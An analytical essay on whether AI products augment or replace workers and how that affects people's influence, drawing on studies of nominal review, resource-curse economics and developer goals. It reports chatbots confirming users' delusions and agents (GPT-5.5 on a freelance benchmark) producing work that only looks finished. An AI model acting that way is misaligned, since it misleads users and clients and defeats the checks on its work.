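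Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna health plan members later sued the company in California over the practice.

Cigna developed the system more than a decade before the report, and it worked by matching entries on a list. Nominal review therefore does not require advanced AI. But a system that can also write a plausible medical reason for each denial might make the review look more thorough even if the doctor does no more work.

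### Code review after output doubled

Review can also become less thorough without anyone designing it that way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

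| Measure | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues attribute only part of the doubling to AI, and their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about half. But pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

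When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, the ones labelled AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments, so reviewers were not simply careless about AI-written code. The main problem was the volume of work, which the company handled largely by moving review to machines.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, or automated reviewers may have done it well enough. These measures would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. The researchers also warn that they studied only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools. The absence of visible harm is still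 not entirely reassuring for human influence, because it gives the company little reason to bring the human reviewers back.

Evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review in AI research software was less common for AI-assisted changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on whether they use AI.

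### How better AI can weaken review

Errors do not necessarily become rarer as AI improves, and a model by the economists Athey, Bryan and Gans shows why. People work harder to inform themselves when their effort is likely to affect the decision, as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence explains in an article about the model. A more reliable AI system makes their effort less likely to matter, and the resulting loss of effort can outweigh the improvement in the system.

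**Worked example (invented figures).** This is a simplified illustration of the incentive rather than the full model. Checking a case costs a reviewer effort worth 1. A reviewer who checks finds 80% of the AI's errors, and each error found brings a reward worth 20. If the AI is wrong in a share *q* of cases, the expected reward for checking one case is

*q* × 0.8 × 20 = 16*q*.

The reviewer checks only if this is more than 1, which requires *q* to be above 6.25%.

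| AI error rate | Expected reward for checking | Does the reviewer check? | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.60 | Yes | 2% |
| 4% | 0.64 | No | 4% |
| 1% | 0.16 | No | 1% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, the reviewer stops checking and the number of errors that reach customers doubles. The employer could get the reviewer to check again by raising the reward for each error found to more than 31.25. If the error rate falls to 1%, fewer errors reach customers than at either of the higher rates, but the reviewer has no effect on that number.

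Athey and her co-authors distinguish four arrangements. With "replacement AI", the system decides and is good enough to do without people. With "unreliable AI", the system also decides, but it makes enough mistakes to keep staff checking. With "augmentation AI", a person decides with help from a good system that does not destroy their motivation. With "antagonistic AI", a person also decides, but the system makes recommendations that the person dislikes and so has a reason to examine. For example, a manager who prefers to hire people like himself might read every application in order to argue against an unbiased system's choices. He would be paying attention, but the company would not get the unbiased hiring it wanted.

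According to Athey, an employer may therefore benefit from leaving a decision to a person even when the AI would decide better, because being in charge motivates people to pay attention. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the extra attention improves the decision, which an employer cannot learn in advance from Athey's model.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer with little control over the outcome may still take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

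One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. They wrongly concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room's design and the managers' neglect of maintenance had helped cause the accident.

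In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but that he would not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish objects to a role in which people watch a machine for hours and must then take over in an emergency, which they do badly. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor the systems more than they fly. When ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed over control, they failed to carry out a basic recovery. Elish does not claim that operators make no mistakes, or that automation has made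 flying more dangerous.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could have known about the fault only from patients' complaints, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

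Companies have a reason to keep a reviewer who contributes nothing to the decision, because the reviewer can act as a crumple zone and take the blame for it. The company then employs the reviewer more for their name than for their judgement. If a patient complains about a denial, for example, the letter carries a doctor's name, even though other people chose what went on the list.

### When people and AI do better together

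Some combinations of people and AI outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

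Much depended on which of the two was better at the task. When people were better, adding AI produced a gain over both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

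Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. People who are bad at the task sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in most human review.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and shares very few studies with the earlier analysis. It found a similar pattern, in which people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). It does not clearly replicate the earlier, encouraging result for tasks at which people are better than AI, since it found no broad advantage over people alone on them. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different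 parts of the task.

The newer figures call for some caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, with little human checking. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the finding about dividing the work is exploratory. But two largely separate bodies of research suggest that letting a person make the final decision on an AI's answer is usually not the best way to combine the two, at least for performance.

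As AI gets better than people at more tasks, a reviewer who overrules it may make the results worse, while one who always agrees has no effect. An employer could see either as a reason to remove the reviewer. However, these experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality. They did not test whether a reviewer would refuse to carry out an accurate but unjust instruction, which is the part of human review that matters most for people's influence.

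### Why approval is not augmentation

By their former colleagues' account, the Cigna doctors neither did the task nor directed it. A product that works this way is closer to replacement at the level of the task, even though someone approves every decision. But a product can run for hours without human approval and still be augmentation if a person sets its direction and properly examines the result.

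A developer or deployer cannot tell whether human review is only nominal by counting how often reviewers disagree with the system, because an attentive reviewer of an excellent system may change as little as one who has stopped reading. They can learn more by inserting known errors, as Anthropic did, or by having someone else examine a sample of approved cases from scratch. If reviewers miss most of the errors, their judgement has little effect on the outcome, even though the product still requires their approval.

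Even a nominal reviewer may keep some influence. If the law requires a doctor's signature, Cigna's doctors could all refuse to sign once they knew what they were signing, and the company could replace them only with other doctors.

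## Why replacing people could cost them influence

The case against replacement products is that whole economies and states depend on people, much as an insurer may depend on its doctors' signatures, and that people would lose influence if this dependence ended. It has four premises:

1. Being needed gives people influence over the institutions that need them.
2. Products that replace people remove the need faster or more fully than products that augment them.
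3. Developers' choices change the mix of augmentation and replacement.
4. The change lasts long enough to matter.

The argument fails if any of these is false. Customers and competitors mainly determine whether developers can change the mix, and for how long. History, politics and experiments offer some evidence on whether being needed gives people influence and whether replacement threatens that influence more than assistance does.

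### Strikes, taxes and refused orders

People can influence an institution by withholding something it needs. Suppose a port earns $1 million a day with its dockworkers but only $100,000 during a strike, when managers can unload just a few ships. A strike costs the port $900,000 a day, so the owners have a reason to accept any demand that would cost them less. Because the owners can calculate this loss in advance, the dockworkers may never have to strike.

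Drago and Laine describe a similar incentive for governments in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on AI and economic power. A state that depends on taxes from wages and businesses collects more when its people are productive, which gives it a reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts. People with education, money and legal rights can then make further demands of the state.

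Governments also need people to carry out orders. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

### AI income and oil income

The Intelligence Curse compares income from AI to income from oil. A rentier state gets most of its money from a natural resource instead of its citizens' work. Such states often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute much of this to incentives, because a government funded by natural resources gains little by educating people it does not need to tax.

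Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect once it can do nearly all work. Companies would earn money from AI systems instead of employees, and governments would tax those companies instead of wages. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to fund schools. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and it has a reason to build other industries because the oil may run out. AI could do that work as well, and it would not run out.

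Norway is an exception. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and the national oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Because the two shares are so similar, the source of a government's income can't explain the difference by itself. Drago and Laine credit Norway's institutions, since it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

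Norway is only partly reassuring, however. The state still has to raise the other 70% of its revenue, including through taxes on wages and purchases, and it needs Norwegians to teach, police and administer the country. Its democracy has survived a large income that does not depend on citizens' work, but nobody knows whether it would survive if the state did not need its citizens at all.

Drago and Laine also discuss two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was 263 per thousand in 1971 and still 109 in 2010. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, therefore exaggerates when it says that most citizens of states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

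Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such rulers can return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. Even so, the case of Oman suggests that people can have influence over their rulers that does not come from their work.

The comparison with oil has another weakness. Oil is scarce, but if many developers sold similar AI systems, competition could push prices down until most of the benefit went to customers. AI companies would then collect much less rent than an oil state does. But governments still would not go back to depending on taxes on wages, because the firms that had replaced their staff with AI would have few employees to tax.

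### Pensioners and forced labourers

Pensioners have influence even though most no longer work. The British government raises the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%. The rule is expensive, but the main parties have been reluctant to drop it because pensioners vote in large numbers. If people had influence only through their work, a government short of money would find pensions easy to cut.

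A defender of the argument can reply that many pensioners have savings from work, and that they live among workers who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. No country consists entirely of people whose work nobody needs, so pensioners cannot show what would happen in one. This reply is reasonable, but pensioners are still evidence that a large group can keep its influence through votes, savings and family ties for decades after employers stop needing it.

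Forced labourers can be needed and still have little influence. Before the American Civil War, cotton planters depended on enslaved people, who had no vote, no wages and no right to leave. Enslaved people resisted by working slowly, escaping and sometimes rebelling. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, a revolt that began in 1791 ended both slavery and French rule. But slaveholders usually kept control because they could punish refusal with extreme violence.

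Being needed therefore gives people influence only if they can also refuse to work, preferably together, without someone forcing them back. The planters relied on overseers, patrols and militias for that force, and those people could in principle have refused too. If AI took over surveillance and armed enforcement, a ruler would no longer have to worry about the enforcers refusing.

### Ownership, votes and redistribution

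People whose work is no longer needed might keep their influence if they had enough property, votes or public support. Kulveit and colleagues accept that investments and public support could keep people well off, but expect them to lose much of their say in economic decisions. A shareholder in an AI company has some say in it without working there, but someone with only a few shares has very little.

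*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, is more optimistic. It points out that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, so governments could direct them to people who lose their jobs. It also proposes political remedies for other kinds of disempowerment.

The usual answer is that these protections may depend on people being needed. Property owners need courts and police to enforce their rights. A basic income continues only as long as the government keeps paying it, and Drago and Laine think that a country that taxed AI to fund one might fall behind its rivals. For this reason, *Position* recommends that governments pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

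*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) casts doubt on whether votes can restrain the companies that control AI. It quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that American voters "were powerless against owners" despite universal suffrage. Polanyi exaggerated, since American voters have elected governments that taxed owners and broke up their monopolies. His claim also undermines the case against ownership, because if voters struggle to control owners, spreading ownership widely would protect people better than the vote does.

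Legal protections such as the right to vote could weaken if states needed people less, but they wouldn't necessarily. Laws and constitutions often outlast the conditions that produced them. People may have won the vote partly because states needed them as workers and soldiers, but they don't lose it when they retire. The disagreement is about how long such protections would last if states needed almost nobody, and no state has ever been in that position.

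### How products change the cost of a strike

The port also illustrates why a product's form might matter. In the table, three different AI systems each raise the port's normal earnings to $1.5 million a day.

| Equipment | Earnings on a normal day | Earnings during a strike | Daily cost of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cranes | $1.0 million | $0.1 million | $0.9 million |
| AI that helps trained crane operators | $1.5 million | $0.1 million | $1.4 million |
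| AI that lets untrained people operate the cranes | $1.5 million | $1.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Cranes that run without operators | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $0 |

AI that helps trained crane operators gives them more leverage, because the port loses more if they stop work. The port may employ fewer of them, but those who remain could be harder to ignore. If the cranes run without operators, the port loses nothing when the former operators strike.

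AI that lets untrained people operate the cranes complicates the second premise. As with the Aviation Maintenance Automator, a person still does the work, but the trained operators lose almost as much leverage as they would if the cranes ran without anyone. People in general lose less, because the port still needs somebody to operate the cranes, and a strike could still stop the port if the new operators supported it.

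Augmentation may also lead to replacement. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* discusses Korinek and Suh's models, in which the outcome depends on whether task complexity has a limit. If it has none, people can keep moving on to harder work, and Nottingham had hoped that AI would help them do so. But the higher their wages, the more an employer saves by automating their jobs. Nottingham therefore concludes that labour's share might fall even if people never run out of harder tasks.

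### Dependence on chatbots

Critics can object that an assistant may disempower people without replacing anyone, by encouraging them to rely on its judgement instead of their own. *Who's in Charge*, the largest study of this, examined one week of conversations from December 2025 on Anthropic's consumer chatbot, 1.5 million in total. The study comes from researchers at Anthropic and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

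By the study's definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mostly assessed the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened the conversations, and another rated the remaining ones on a scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating.

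The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each type appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, and one typical complaint was "it wasn't me". These figures probably understate the harm, since users may not notice it or may never tell the chatbot.

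About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. The study is therefore weak evidence about influence at work and better evidence about people's private lives, where being needed by an employer matters less.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A developer who trains an assistant to please its users might therefore make it more disempowering without intending to. Potential for disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and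 late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

### Lost skill

Assistance could also make people less needed by weakening their skills. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). Participants solved practice problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the AI the solutions, so participants could ask it for the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

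| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

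How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so people less interested in the task may have asked for more answers.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the test followed immediately, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The control group had also just had more practice working alone. The experiments therefore show that people may benefit less from practice when they let AI do it for them, but not that months of assistance destroy existing skills.

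Evidence from professional work is mixed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on a later quiz and the other group averaged 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People especially need that skill to supervise AI. But Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost existing skills.

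A study of colonoscopy comes closer to testing for lost skill. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI, down from 28.4% before. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains that before-and-after comparisons like this one cannot separate lost skill from long-term trends or changes in effort or patients.

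Assistance can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the first test, which might explain part of their advantage. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several such trials. In general, people learned more when they used AI to explain ideas than when they used it to produce the answer, although here too they chose how to use it.

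Losing a skill does not always mean losing influence. *Who's in Charge* does not count sailors who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars as disempowered. A programmer who can no longer find an AI system's mistakes is in a worse position, because they add so little to the system's work that their employer has less reason to keep them.

This evidence qualifies the second premise but doesn't overturn it. Assistance can weaken people's skills, but the effect seems to depend on how they use it, and they usually still get some practice. Someone whose task has been automated gets no practice at it on the job. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and workers also have less reason to invest in learning a task once it looks likely to be automated, even if the automation is years away.

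### Resistance and conflict

People might also fight back long before they lost their influence. This is the main objection in *Why do we need social singularity*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows or reverses a trend.

Jedlička thinks these scenarios overlook several social processes, including interpretation. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. If a prediction about AI is widely believed, people could instead act to prevent it from coming true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to change its course.

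Collective action is another omission. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups.

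Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has stronger traditions of labour protection than the United States, and the Chinese government has more control over how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues suggest it could be. Within a country, some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may resent AI that limits their freedom.

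The critique is convincing as an objection to a smooth, uniform decline, but it does much less to undermine the idea that being needed gives people influence. Strikes are among Jedlička's own examples, and they work because employers need the strikers. Dockworkers who protest before a port installs automated cranes can still shut it down. If they wait until afterwards, they will have to rely on voters, courts or sabotage.

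Jedlička does not claim to predict what will happen, and acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. A government could suppress unrest and emerge stronger. The gradual scenario could also unfold for years before a revolt interrupted it.

### The weakest version of the argument

These objections leave a narrower argument, which applies where people have influence partly because they can refuse to cooperate. A product that lets an institution manage without them makes their refusal less effective. A product that still requires their skill and judgement usually does less harm to that influence, for as long as employers keep using it. This does not show that people in general will lose power. How much they lose overall depends on their votes, property and legal rights, and on whether they act while refusing would still cause someone problems.

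## What AI developers say they are building

Some AI developers say they want to build a system that can do most human work without people. Stated goals matter because the case against replacement products assumes that developers' choices affect how many people institutions need. But a goal can be little more than a way to measure progress, and several firms that want AI to match people at most tasks also sell AI assistants.

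### OpenAI's definitions

Several leading developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do most tasks at least as well as a person. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, a tool that made every lawyer ten times as productive would not be AGI, because lawyers would still direct it.

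OpenAI has not always defined AGI in the same way. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, mentions AGI only twice in *Our principles*. He lists "empowerment" as one of the company's five principles and says it wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new principles as less concerned with AGI and more with power.

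However, someone could have access to an excellent AI system while no employer or government depends on their work. Altman writes that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can participate in "value creation", but does not specify whether people would participate as workers, owners or recipients of public payments.

### DeepMind's levels of autonomy

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original definition, from a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technologies, already involved replacing people. It described systems usable in industry or war "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". A later definition, popularised by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, requires only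 that a machine can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, whether or not anyone would use it in place of a person.

Morris and colleagues propose to rate AI systems on performance and generality. Performance compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median adult, an "expert" one matches the top 10%, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Generality is the range of tasks for which this holds. Autonomy has its own scale:

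| Autonomy level | Roles of person and AI | Example | One of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching on paper | None from AI |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Loss of skill |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does something substantial when asked | Summarising documents | Too much trust |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Practising chess with an AI | Rapid social change |
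| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Mass displacement of labour |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | An autonomous personal assistant | Concentration of power |

More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but nobody has to use those levels. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may still want ordinary cars for driving lessons, licence tests or pleasure. Morris and colleagues also argue that whether a system counts as AGI should depend on what it can do, not on how people deploy it. They criticise OpenAI's definition partly because economic value is only realised through deployment. In their scheme, a system capable of replacing most workers would count as AGI even if every worker kept their job.

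The paper treats autonomy and capability as separate but expects them to rise together. It also describes the autonomy level as a choice for system designers and end users, leaving out employers. An employer could stay at level 4, with a person guiding every AI system, and still dismiss most of its staff.

Other scales define levels by AI's ability to replace people. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has three levels, and the second starts when AI can fully replace people in real-world tasks.

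### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mechanize

The other large developers are less specific about whether people would still do the work. Morris and colleagues quote a 2023 mission statement from Anthropic, to "ensure transformative AI helps people and society", which is compatible with either answer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more concrete description in an October 2024 essay of a future AI that could autonomously complete tasks lasting days or weeks, as a clever employee would, asking for clarification when needed.

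Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came closest to rejecting replacement as a goal. In July 2025 he said the company wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to use for their own aims, while others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its AI division, said in November 2025 that it would pursue a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people and stays under their control. Two years earlier he had proposed a test that would require an AI system to do the work of a whole business by turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

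Developers' statements about what they are building are weak evidence about their products. When Zuckerberg made his, he was recruiting researchers and distinguishing Meta from its competitors. An AI system that serves its user's aims can also still put other people out of work.

*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the start-up Mechanize announced on its website that it would "enable the full automation of the economy" and gave the world's total wages as its potential market. The company planned to start with office work, since manual labour would require robots. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, said that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in complementary roles that AI could not perform. He added that people also have income from rents, dividends and welfare.

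The first part of this reply conflicts with the company's aim, because full automation would leave no complementary roles. That part could still be true during a long transition. The second part covers income but not how people living on welfare would influence the government that paid them.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has gone furthest in setting dates for automating a particular job, that of its own researchers. Its *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, also working under human supervision, by March 2028. According to OpenAI, "people still set our research priorities", judge ideas and results,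 and decide whether to deploy systems.

AI agents already do a lot of the work in OpenAI's research organisation. By mid-August, it used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's own preliminary measurements, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

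The intern seems to replace researchers in individual tasks but augment them in their jobs overall. Its effect on other staff may be different. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements. (Fortune (2026) reported that several had stopped.) With a more helpful tool, researchers need these colleagues less for that task, though OpenAI does not report that anyone lost a job as a result.

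OpenAI also measured how much decision-making it leaves to agents by sorting the text they produced by type of work. It found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. This is somewhat reassuring, but planning might remain a small fraction of the text even if agents made most of the important choices. Choosing which of two experiments to run may take one sentence, while the code for the experiment takes thousands of lines.

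OpenAI has argued that the human role becomes more important as AI improves, and that a key long-term role for people will be to decide what is worth doing. That would be augmentation in the sense that people direct the work, but it would preserve much less human influence if a few people could direct work that thousands used to do.

### How a score can shape a product

How a developer defines its goal can affect the product by changing how the developer measures progress. If the goal is to match people at a job, the developer needs examples of the job and a way to score the model's work. It can then train models on similar tasks, reward them for high scores and release the version that does best. Mechanize planned to sell material for this, including simulated workplaces where developers could train and test agents.

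Suppose the developer of the motor-insurance tool has two versions of its model and tests each on 100 claims, with and without a handler.

| | Settled correctly by the AI alone | Settled correctly by a handler with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80 | 84 |
| Version B | 70 | 92 |

In this invented example, version B makes more mistakes than version A but explains its doubts clearly, so a handler can catch most of the mistakes. Version A would score higher in a test of the AI alone, but an insurer that kept its handlers would do better with B. A developer relying on such a test could choose A without wanting to replace handlers. Some researchers have built benchmarks that score people and AI together, but many prominent benchmarks test only the AI.

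### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI developed it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark has 240 real projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

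An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

| Best result | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| At launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
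| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026). They predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the best current model might do better. Besides better models, the rise reflects larger budgets and automated feedback. Early agents could spend at most $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150, and the newer agents had a second AI system that criticised their work until it passed review.

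The benchmark scores a project as a success only if the AI finishes it alone. An agent's ring design that a jeweller could fix in ten minutes would count as a failure, even though it might save the jeweller a day. The automation rate therefore can't show how much an agent would help a freelancer. A high rate also wouldn't mean that AI can do a freelancer's whole job, because the projects exclude work that requires talking to the client, and freelancers often have to find out what a client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on such tests would not imply that AI could automate whole digital professions.

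AI scores on professional work can depend heavily on the test's design. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, gives the AI much more detailed instructions than the Remote Labor Index does. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* reports that human raters preferred the best model's work on GDPval to the professional's in 47% of cases, at a time when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index passed 2.5% of projects. Someone had to write GDPval's detailed instructions, and in an office that would be part of the job.

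People still have to do the scoring. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from the 3D model the client needed. The evaluators could see this by opening the model. Developers who train agents with such a judge might teach them to produce work that only looks finished.

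### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson argues that human-likeness is the wrong goal for AI research. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. A machine that copies human abilities can easily replace the people who have them, so bargaining power passes to whoever controls the machine. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who lose their power may then be unable to change the system under which they lost it.

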